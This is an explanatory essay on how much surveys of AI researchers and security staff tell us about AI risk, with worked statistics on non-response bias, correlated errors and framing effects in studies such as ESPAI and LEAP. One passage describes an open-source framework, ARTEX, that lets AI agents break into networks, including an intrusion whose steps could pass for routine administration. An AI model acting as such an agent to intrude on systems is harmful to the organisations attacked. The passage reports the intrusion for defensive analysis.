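# Practitioner Opinion Surveys as Evidence About Emerging AI Risks

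## What are practitioner surveys of AI risk, and what would make one evidence?

A practitioner survey of AI risk asks people who build, secure, study or manage AI systems what they expect, fear or have already experienced. Academics have polled AI specialists about the future of their field since at least 2009, and security software companies now poll security staff. Risk assessments, news stories and policy papers cite the resulting percentages, usually as evidence that some danger is large or near.

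Two results are typical. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has repeated several times since 2016. A majority of them, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), gave at least a 5% chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Two years later, Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) put the share of security professionals who are concerned about AI agents at 92%. (An agent here is software that carries out tasks on a company's systems with little supervision.)

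Both findings are about people, and it takes an argument to draw conclusions about AI from them. If agents were a serious danger to company networks, nine in ten security staff would probably be concerned. But nine in ten might also be concerned if agents were a manageable nuisance, since worrying about new software with access to company data is a large part of their job. The ESPAI figure is at least an estimate of something in the world, but nobody can compare it with an outcome. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' predictions are no reliable guide to the truth and offer them as one piece of a puzzle.

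Such a survey can by itself settle one kind of dispute, about what practitioners believe. Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, points out in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that commentators have often assumed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk. ESPAI's results refute that, but they don't settle the much harder question of whether the worry is correct.

### The three populations

Pollsters draw on three groups, and each is well placed to observe something different.

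Researchers study and build AI systems, so they see which tasks a model fails at, how quickly the failures disappear, and what training does and does not fix. They have no special insight into how companies deploy AI, how governments respond or what criminals do with it, and Grace and colleagues note that they may also lack general forecasting skill. They also do not all see the same systems. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, professors and employees of leading laboratories will soon be giving opinions about different systems, and a survey that pools their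 answers will average opinions based on very unequal information.

Security staff see attacks, alerts and breaches on their own networks, so they are the natural people to ask whether AI is already doing harm, but they often have to infer that AI was involved. In November 2026 Darktrace's analysts described intrusions with apparent links to ARTEX, an open-source framework that lets AI agents scan and break into networks with little human input. In one case an attacker used a compromised account to collect keys and secrets across a customer's cloud systems. The intrusion began from an internet address linked to ARTEX in public scanning data, but many of the later steps could have passed for ordinary administration and were recognizable as an attack only when viewed in sequence. Darktrace's analysts were specialists with detailed logs, and a manager who ticks a box about "AI-powered threats"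 in an online poll usually has less evidence to go on.

Executives see budgets, losses, contracts and hiring plans, and they decide what their organisations adopt, but they learn most of what they know about the technology from others. The leaders of AI companies differ because they have access to unreleased systems and a commercial interest in what people believe about them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) contrasts these leaders, who predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–2029, with a panel of outside and industry experts, most of whom rejected such short timelines. The leaders may know something the panel doesn't, or they may have reasons to talk up their products, and the forecasts alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

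The groups overlap in practice. Most of the 1,540 people in Darktrace's sample held leadership roles, so a headline about "security professionals" mostly describes managers.

### The four kinds of item

What the pollsters ask matters even more. Survey items (the individual questions) about AI risk come in four kinds, and people often quote them as if they were interchangeable.

A report of experience describes something that has already happened. In the Darktrace poll, 73% of respondents said that AI-powered threats were already having a significant impact on their organisation. Other people can, in principle, check such claims against records. The FBI, for instance, counted nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the 2022 figure. This is only a rough check, because the FBI total includes crime that didn't involve AI and "significant" has no fixed threshold.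 Researchers report experience too. In the ESPAI, 60% of respondents said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

A rating of concern is an answer on a scale such as "no concern" to "extreme concern." The 92% figure comes from ratings of this kind, as do the results from a set of ESPAI questions in which 1,345 researchers rated eleven scenarios for the next thirty years. In that set, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Grace and colleagues concede that a scenario might get a high rating because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their data don't show which. Ratings are also very hard to refute. If agents cause no serious breach in the next five years, someone who was "very concerned" can reply that the concern prevented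 one.

A ranking shows which risks respondents worry about most, but not how large those risks are. In the Darktrace poll, exposure of sensitive data ranked first among worries about AI in the workplace, at 61%, and breaches of regulation ranked second, at 56%. This order can help a security team decide what to fix first, but every risk on the list could grow tenfold without changing it. Respondents can also rate a problem as important without ranking it above others. ESPAI presented researchers with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for instead of what you want. Some 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Quoting only the 54% therefore gives a rather different impression from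 quoting both answers.

The remaining kind is the probability forecast, the only one that anyone can score directly. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects repeated forecasts from experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts across many subjects. In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely it was that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert answered 62%, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. These forecasts may be badly wrong, but the question has a threshold and a deadline, so people should be able to tell who was closer by 2051 at the latest.

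The form of a question does not guarantee any of this. One version of the ESPAI extinction question has no deadline, so the answer could never be scored as "no", however much time passed without the event. If humans did go extinct, no one would be alive to score it as "yes".

### Likelihood ratio, calibration and the Brier score

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how much a survey result should change someone's mind. It is the probability of getting that result if the risk is high, divided by the probability of getting it if the risk is low.

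likelihood ratio = P(result, if the risk is high) ÷ P(result, if the risk is low)

To use invented numbers, suppose the poll of security staff has a 95% chance of finding nine in ten respondents concerned if agents are going to cause serious breaches, and an 80% chance if they are not. The ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A ratio of 1 would make the result worthless as evidence, so a ratio of 1.2 should change a reader's estimate of the risk only slightly.

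That calculation depends on how differently the respondents would have answered in a safer world, not on the 92% itself. A poll in which only 30% reported concern could be much stronger evidence if its respondents rarely worry without cause.

Scoring people's past forecasts shows how good their judgement has been, which helps in estimating how differently they would have answered. One measure is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events, about ten of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated just by quoting the long-run average every time, so *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) pairs calibration with resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that occur than to those that do not.

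The Brier score reflects both. For a single yes-or-no event it is

Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Scorers average it over many questions.

In 2022, for example, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 169 experts and superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity. One question was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The experts' forecast scores (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84, and the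 superforecasters' scores about 0.95, both much worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

A single question can't show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since events with a true probability of 8.6% happen about one time in twelve. Judging calibration requires many resolved forecasts, and these are scarce. At that first assessment, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes, and several of those concerned climate technology or weapons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

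### The chain from opinion to evidence

For most survey results, then, there is no score to consult. What one can do instead is ask whether information about the risk could have made its way from the world into the published number. It has to pass four links:

1. The respondents have information that bears on the risk.
2. The question draws that information out.
3. The sample keeps it, so that the people who answered do not distort the picture.
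4. The report states the result correctly.

A failure at any one link can spoil the result, even if the others are sound. The following sections assess each link, with a few examples of failure.

A job title in AI doesn't guarantee that a respondent has relevant information about its risks. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes AI experts who are highly skilled in machine learning but have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, and finds that those who know least about AI safety are also the least concerned about catastrophe. Lack of knowledge may explain their lack of concern, but people who already fear a catastrophe are also more likely to read about it, which would produce the same pattern. AI Impacts reports, however, that ESPAI respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave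 the same 5% median for extinction or severe disempowerment as the full sample, while those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. The finding may be robust, or 5% may be what people say when they have no particular basis for a number.

Even well-informed respondents may give answers that don't reflect what they know. ESPAI takes about 15 minutes, and its organisers pay participants regardless of their answers. Murphy and colleagues worry that participants in such surveys have little time to think, and that some use their answers to express what they would like to happen. LEAP therefore ties part of its payment to accuracy. Its median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. Answers can also change with the wording of a question, even when it asks the same thing. ESPAI has found large effects of this kind, which are called framing effects.

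Careful questions can't correct for an unrepresentative sample. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a question adapted from ESPAI's on extinction and disempowerment. Before the event began, the audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers in ESPAI, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Some of that gap may come from small changes to the question and from the two years of AI progress between the surveys. But people who choose to spend an evening hearing about AI risk are not representative of any wider group, and this very likely affected the result.

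Even careful organisations sometimes misreport survey results. The web version of Darktrace's executive summary prints 87% under the caption that belongs to the 92% figure. The Forecasting Research Institute made a subtler mistake with its LEAP survey. It asked panelists what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute first published as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected a quarter of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would answer 25% for "rapid" while giving it no chance. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out the mismatch, and according to a later comment on *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute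 rewrote the passage to match the survey question.

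## Who answers, and whom do they speak for?

The sample is the third link in that chain. ESPAI is a good survey for examining it because its organisers have published unusually full details of whom they invited and who replied, and because other AI researchers have criticised its sample.

### How ESPAI finds its respondents

For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI or in the journal JMLR. They found email addresses for 20,066 of these people, but 1,607 of the addresses didn't work. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 answered, a response rate of 15%.

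The organisers tried to keep opinions about risk from affecting who took part. Their invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention danger. They sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders afterwards. In a small trial, they offered $50 to about a thousand researchers and nothing to another thousand. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps because people who answer for the money are less likely to be answering out of conviction.

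Recipients could still guess more than the invitation stated, because it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022 Katja Grace tried different combinations of logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group well known for its alarm about AI. AI Impacts reports that every combination had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders, though Grace adds that this was not a careful experiment.

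Authors at six venues are a narrower group than "AI researchers", the phrase most headlines use. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the organisers had left out FAccT and AIES, the leading conferences on AI and ethics. The survey also excludes engineers who build AI products without publishing, and researchers whose employers keep their work secret. Still, the organisers had a proper sampling frame, meaning a list of the people they could have invited. A poll of an opt-in panel, whose members sign up to take surveys, has no such list, so nobody can work out what share of a profession answered.

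The figures are also three years old. AI Impacts ran ESPAI again in 2024 but had not published the results by late March 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems. In ESPAI 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted that much, but a different question or a different mix of respondents could produce the same gap even if opinion had not changed.

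### What a 15% response rate leaves open

In the 2023 ESPAI survey, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as human extinction, if machines come to outperform people at every task. The usual margin of error for a sample of this size is about two percentage points, but it covers only random sampling error, not any bias that arises because respondents chose whether to answer.

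Without any assumption about the people who stayed silent, the true share among all those invited could lie almost anywhere. If no non-respondent gave 10% or more, it is

0.15 × 38% = 5.7%

and if every one of them did, it is

5.7% + 85% = 90.7%

The distance between these bounds is always the share of people who did not answer, however many did. A larger survey can therefore be less informative. O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London collected 53% more responses than ESPAI, but AI Impacts puts their response rate at 4%, so their bounds lie 96 points apart. (AI Impacts also faults their choice of whom to invite as opaque. It is judging a rival survey, but the response rate is not a matter of opinion.)

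Some readers conclude that a 15% response rate makes the results worthless. In the comments on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a post presenting the findings, one critic pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for survey response rates above 60%. That would be a great improvement, but the bounds on the 38% would still run from 23% to 63%. Even medical journals rely on a judgement that non-respondents are not wildly different from respondents, and the argument about ESPAI is really about how different they are. The error in a published percentage is

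error = share not answering × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

With 85% not answering, a ten-point difference in opinion between the two groups puts the result wrong by 8.5 points.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to the critic by asking how large the effect could plausibly be. He started from the roughly 40% of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and supposed that concerned people were more likely to answer. If they were 1.5 times as likely to answer as everyone else, the true share of concerned researchers would be 31%. For example, if 308 of 1,000 invited researchers were concerned, and 19.5% of them replied compared with 13% of the other 692, there would be 60 concerned respondents out of 150, or 40%.

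The same arithmetic works for any ratio, and for another ESPAI result, the 58% of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance:

| How often concerned people answer, relative to others | True share if the survey reports 40% | True share if the survey reports 58% |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as often | 50% | 67% |
| Equally often | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 times as often | 31% | 48% |
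| Twice as often | 25% | 41% |
| Three times as often | 18% | 32% |

Christiano thought a ratio of 1.5 was about the most one should expect. The largest differences in response that the organisers measured between groups, such as academics and industry researchers, were roughly that size, and he saw no reason why opinions about risk should matter more when the invitation didn't mention risk. That seems right for ESPAI, but it would not hold for a survey that advertised its subject. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had a median near 50%, which suggests how strongly opinions about risk can then affect who takes part.

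But even a ratio of 1.5 would lower the share of AI researchers who see at least a 5% chance of disaster from 58% to 48%, and a ratio of 1.4 is enough to bring it down to half. People who quote the survey should probably not rely on the word "majority", though the difference between 48% and 58% matters little to anyone deciding whether to take the risk seriously.

### The people who declined

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a survey invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. To answer some, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not all researchers accept, and he thought almost any answer to those questions could be used to support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents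 were doing a careful risk analysis.

If many sceptics did the same, the published figures are too high. But the effect on ESPAI's results is limited, because only 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. If all 492 were sceptics who would have put the probability of extremely bad outcomes below 5%, including them would lower the 38% to 32% and the 58% to 49%. This is a worst case, since people abandon surveys for many reasons, and according to AI Impacts the survey first mentioned human extinction on its third page, after many of them had probably left.

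That leaves about 15,200 people who never opened the survey. Most of them had received only a vague invitation, so dislike of the questions can't explain much of their silence. Mitchell was invited too, and she says she doesn't respond to emails from strangers asking her to do more work. Her reason has nothing to do with AI risk, but she suspects that it skews the sample towards junior people and people keen to make their voices heard.

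Grace's 2024 invitation included a link for explaining a refusal, and 12 of the tens of thousands of people invited used it. Two of them refused partly to prevent consequences they expected from the research. One mentioned campaigns to slow AI down, and the other mentioned long-term risks drawing attention away from systemic problems. Grace suggests from this very limited evidence that opinion might account for something like 10% of refusals, and thinks even that unlikely. If 10% of non-respondents were sceptics and the rest resembled the respondents, the 38% would fall to 35% and the 58% to 53%.

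People who dislike the survey sometimes take part in it. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and his answers are in the data, but he later regretted it and complained that the survey encouraged baseless speculation about extinction.

Grace first replied to the critics that it was worth running at least one survey on whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. She later gave a statistical reply in AI Impacts' FAQ. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and those who had given the subject little or no thought produced the same 5% median as the full sample. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because it alarms them, so alarmed volunteers probably don't explain the 5% median.

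This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's objection, because removing enthusiasts from the sample doesn't add the people who had thought about the question, found it misguided and didn't respond. The check also applies only to the median. In Grace and colleagues' data, respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median answer of 9%, so extra enthusiasts could still have inflated the share of answers at 10% or above.

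The organisers also looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Neither gap seems to have distorted the results much. Industry researchers and academics gave the same 5% median for extinction, and 59% of the highly cited authors gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, almost the same as the overall share. People in Asia were also somewhat under-represented, and respondents who had studied there gave a higher median, 10%, which suggests that a balanced sample would have produced slightly higher estimates. However, respondents with at least 20 years in their field were less worried, with 48% giving a chance of 5% or more.

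This is reassuring about traits one can look up, but it can't rule out that worried people were more willing to reply than others of the same age, country and employer.

### Pressing non-respondents for an answer

The only direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to get some of them to answer after all. Müller and Bostrom (2016) tried this in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 the two philosophers asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and what would follow. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, was among those who refused, calling the questionnaire biased and a waste of time.

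Müller and Bostrom worried that others had stayed away for the same reason. They picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by personal email, explaining that their answers would help to measure bias. Three replied. These three did not expect such machines later than the average respondent in their groups, so Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry, though they admitted that three answers were too few for a confident judgement. The check is weaker than its size suggests, because the 25 people who did not answer a personal appeal are the ones most likely to share Dreyfus's view. It also compared only dates, so it could not show whether non-respondents were less afraid of the result.

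The same survey contains much better evidence that recruitment matters, in the differences between the four groups. The last column is the average probability that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome, which the questionnaire described as an existential catastrophe:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
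| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |

Müller and Bostrom had recently hosted the general-intelligence conferences, whose attendees belonged to a movement that wants AI research to aim at human-level intelligence. These attendees made up 20% of those invited to take the survey but 42% of those who answered. The published average for all respondents was 18%, but weighting each group by the number of people invited instead of the number who replied would lower it to about 12%. Anyone who quotes the overall figure as the view of "experts" is mostly quoting the two groups from Müller and Bostrom's own events.

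ESPAI avoids this problem by drawing all its respondents from one kind of list, but surveys with similar lists can still produce different results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 2,652 people invited, 524 (20%) responded, and their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The ESPAI median was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, when the survey invited authors from two venues, so a steady drift in opinion can't explain the lower number. The gap probably shows roughly how much these medians depend on who runs the survey and who replies.

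### How much 2,778 opinions are worth

If all 18,459 researchers had answered, the organisers would know exactly what this population believes, but the researchers could still share the same errors.

Averaging many guesses works well when people's errors are independent, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Grace and colleagues rely on this effect when they note that the average of many noisy predictions can be fairly accurate even if each one is poor. But errors with a common cause don't cancel. If a thousand people get their view of AI from the same few papers, products and news stories, and those sources are wrong, the average will be off by about as much as the sources are.

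The effective sample size measures the loss. It is the number of independent respondents whose average would be as accurate as the average of the actual, correlated ones:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of respondents and r is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each person's error has variance σ², the average of n independent answers has variance σ²/n. A correlation of r between every pair multiplies this by 1 + (n − 1)r, which is equivalent to dividing the sample size by that factor.

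With n = 2,778 and r = 0.05,

2,778 ÷ (1 + 2,777 × 0.05) = 2,778 ÷ 139.85 ≈ 20

If respondents' errors have a correlation of 0.05, which most people would call negligible, the average of 2,778 researchers' answers is only about as accurate as the average of 20 answers with independent errors. If a typical respondent is off by 20 percentage points, the average of all the answers would typically be off by about 4.5 points, compared with 0.4 if the errors were independent.

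Adding respondents barely helps, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.05, a hundred respondents are equivalent to 17 independent ones, and ten times ESPAI's sample would be equivalent to only 20. But the result depends heavily on r. ESPAI's actual sample would be equivalent to about 97 independent respondents if r were 0.01, and to five if r were 0.2. Nobody knows the right value for ESPAI's questions about catastrophe, because measuring it requires outcomes to compare the answers with.

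ESPAI's respondents can share errors even though they disagree so much. If their errors have a correlation of 0.05, 95% of the variation in those errors is individual, so their answers will be scattered widely around an average that is itself wrong.

There are good reasons to expect some correlation among respondents' answers. Christiano, commenting on Grace's post, interprets the survey responses as intuitive reactions from typical machine-learning researchers who have not thought very seriously about the effects of AI. That fits the finding in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that AI experts have had limited exposure to AI safety. Researchers who have not thought much about the question are likely to rely on views already circulating in their field. Their opinions also shift together. Respondents to the 2016 survey gave machines an even chance of outperforming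 people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which followed the release of ChatGPT and a year of intense public debate. Researchers may have been right to revise their views, but because thousands of them were reacting to the same events, their answers should not be counted as thousands of independent pieces of evidence.

A median of 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 is good evidence that the belief is stable among these researchers. The repetition adds much less evidence that the belief is true, because each survey drew on a community with largely the same training and reading.

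The effective sample size matters only when someone uses the answers as evidence about AI. If the goal is to learn what researchers think, all 2,778 respondents count, subject to the doubts about who replied.

### When a job selects for belief

The members of some groups agree because of how they came to join. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company building advanced AI polls its own staff and the public. It finds that 90% of the staff but only 40% of the public expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery within five years, though the two groups largely agree about what AI can already do.

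The staff's agreement would be unsurprising. People who expect AI to transform science within a few years have a strong reason to apply to a company trying to build such systems, while skeptics will mostly work elsewhere. Employees who stop believing this are more likely to leave. Those who stay work with colleagues who have similar expectations, and they stand to gain if the company succeeds. Any of these effects could produce close to 90% agreement whether or not the discovery is coming, so the likelihood ratio for the staff's agreement would probably not be far above 1.

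A milder version of this selection affects ESPAI. As one commenter on Grace's post said, people who think AI is promising are more likely to become AI researchers. The effect on answers about danger is harder to predict, because people who expect AI to be powerful may fear it more, but those who fear it most may refuse to work on it.

But explaining why a belief is common in a group does not show that it is false. People may join such a company because they already hold the belief, and some may also have good evidence for it. Staff may work with unreleased models and see how fast they improve, which the public can't. The public's 40% would not be a neutral baseline either, since most people have had little reason to study the question and many will have formed their view from older or weaker systems. If the groups agree about present abilities, they probably differ mainly over the rate of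 progress, where inside knowledge might help but wishful thinking is also easy. We can't tell these explanations apart from the size of the gap. It would be more useful to compare staff who had seen the newest models with staff who had not, or to have a record of what the same people predicted two or three years earlier.

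## How much does the wording decide the result?

Even respondents who know a lot about AI can give answers that depend mostly on how a question is worded. Grace and colleagues tested for this by giving different versions of several ESPAI questions to randomly chosen groups. Random assignment should have made the groups' views similar, so any large gap between their answers comes from the wording.

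### Tasks and occupations

The widest gap is between two questions about when machines will be able to do everything that people do. Grace and colleagues asked one group about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." They asked a smaller group about "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable." An occupation becomes automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers." They told both groups to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption", meaning what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them for it.

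Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier. In all three surveys it was much later:

| Survey | 50% chance of doing every task | 50% chance of doing every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

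A researcher aged 30 in 2023 would be 54 at the first of that year's dates and 123 at the second.

Grace and colleagues don't attribute the whole gap to a framing effect, because the two versions differ in more than their definitions. Only the group asked about tasks had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", so the other group may have allowed for wars or economic collapse. The order of questions differed too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected would be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought about which jobs are hardest to automate will probably give a later date. In the 2024 preprint, Grace and colleagues also suggest that "occupations" may have brought physical work to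 mind where "tasks" did not, and that some people may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

So nobody can say how much of the 69 years comes from changing one word. But most of these explanations give no reason to think the true date is later. Disruption is the exception, but it could explain a gap this large only if respondents thought a very serious setback was quite likely.

### A year or a probability

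ESPAI's other timing experiment is cleaner, because both groups considered the same event under the same definition. Half the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the event to become that likely. The other half were given three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and estimated the probability of the event within each. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 17 years, and the second group's implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues weighted the two groups equally to get the published date of 2047, and they say they don't know which group is more accurate.

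Those figures come from curves that the researchers fitted to the answers. The raw answers appear in a reanalysis by Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and the median ones make the problem easier to see:

| Machines can do | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation | 70 years | 2% |

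Researchers gave the same event a 50% chance of happening within 20 years when asked for the number of years, but a 30% chance when asked for the probability. If the groups had consistent views, the top right cell would contain 50%. When the question was about occupations and asked for a probability, researchers gave 2%.

Asking respondents to name the year in which the chance of an event reaches 90% probably encourages them to assume that it will. They could write "never", and a few did, but the answer box was marked "years", which suggests a number. Respondents asked for the chance within ten years could simply enter 0%. The effect also appears in much more ordinary questions, such as when machines could replace retail salespeople. Respondents who estimated probabilities gave a median chance of 50% by 2043, while about 85% of those who named years put the 50% point at 2043 or sooner.

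Comparisons between surveys are more reliable than the dates themselves, because a bias that affects every survey equally drops out when one result is subtracted from another. Even the longer of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that researchers expected a shorter wait in 2023 than in 2022, even if 2047 itself is inaccurate. To keep the surveys comparable, Grace and colleagues preserved a mistake from an earlier survey, which made 40 years the longest period in the question about tasks, instead of the 50 used in other questions. Trends can still differ between questions. From 2016 to 2022, the date for tasks moved one year earlier while the date for occupations moved 26 years later, although only 97 people answered about occupations in 2016.

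### The extinction questions

The answers about catastrophe look much steadier. Grace and colleagues asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and varied the cause and the deadline:

| Cause and deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
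| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

All respondents also answered a more general question, in which they divided 100% probability among five outcomes of machines surpassing people, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5%.

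Grace and colleagues call these results mostly consistent. The typical researcher's answer is a few percent under several wordings, so the finding doesn't depend on a single phrase. But 10% is twice 5%, just as 34 years is twice 17. The difference looks small only because both percentages are small, and anyone who multiplies the probability by the size of the harm will get a result twice as large from one wording as from the other.

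The narrower question, about extinction from losing control of AI systems, also got the higher number. Losing control is one of several ways AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction by all of them together. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the gap between the two means, 3.2 percentage points, is about 2.7 times its standard error, and the 2022 survey found the same medians of 5% and 10%. Naming a concrete route to disaster probably makes the disaster easier to imagine.

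Adding a deadline of a century to the question should have lowered the answers, but the median stayed at 5% and the mean fell by only 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance. Perhaps respondents think that any such catastrophe would come within a century, which would be a reasonable view for people who expect machines to surpass them by 2047. Or perhaps they were expressing general unease as a percentage and paid little attention to the deadline.

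Medians of this kind also track change poorly, because people usually give small probabilities as round numbers. Suppose that 40 of 100 respondents answer below 5%, 20 answer exactly 5%, and 40 answer 10% or more. The median is 5%. If nine of those who answered 5% switch to 10%, the median stays at 5%, but if eleven switch, it jumps to 10%. In ESPAI, the median answer to the general question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023, yet the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Part of the agreement between the general question and the other three may also come from people repeating their answers, since each respondent answered the general question and one of the variants.

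None of the variants changed the answer format, which was always a percentage, yet this could matter more than anything else. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an earlier survey by the same institute, in which members of the public estimated the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median was 5% when they answered in percent. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. Grace and colleagues discuss a gap of similar size in the public's estimates for AI. They think training in mathematics may protect researchers from such large swings, and point out that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. Both points are reasonable, but the only real test would be to give half of the researchers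 the "1 in X" form, which ESPAI has not done.

The outcome in the question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which many people would want to keep apart. A researcher who gives extinction a 0.5% chance and permanent disempowerment a 9.5% chance should answer 10%, and so should one who gives extinction 10% and disempowerment 0%. Newspapers will report that both see a 10% chance of extinction. "Disempowerment" is also open to interpretation. Some respondents may have pictured enslavement, and others a comfortable world in which machines make all the important decisions.

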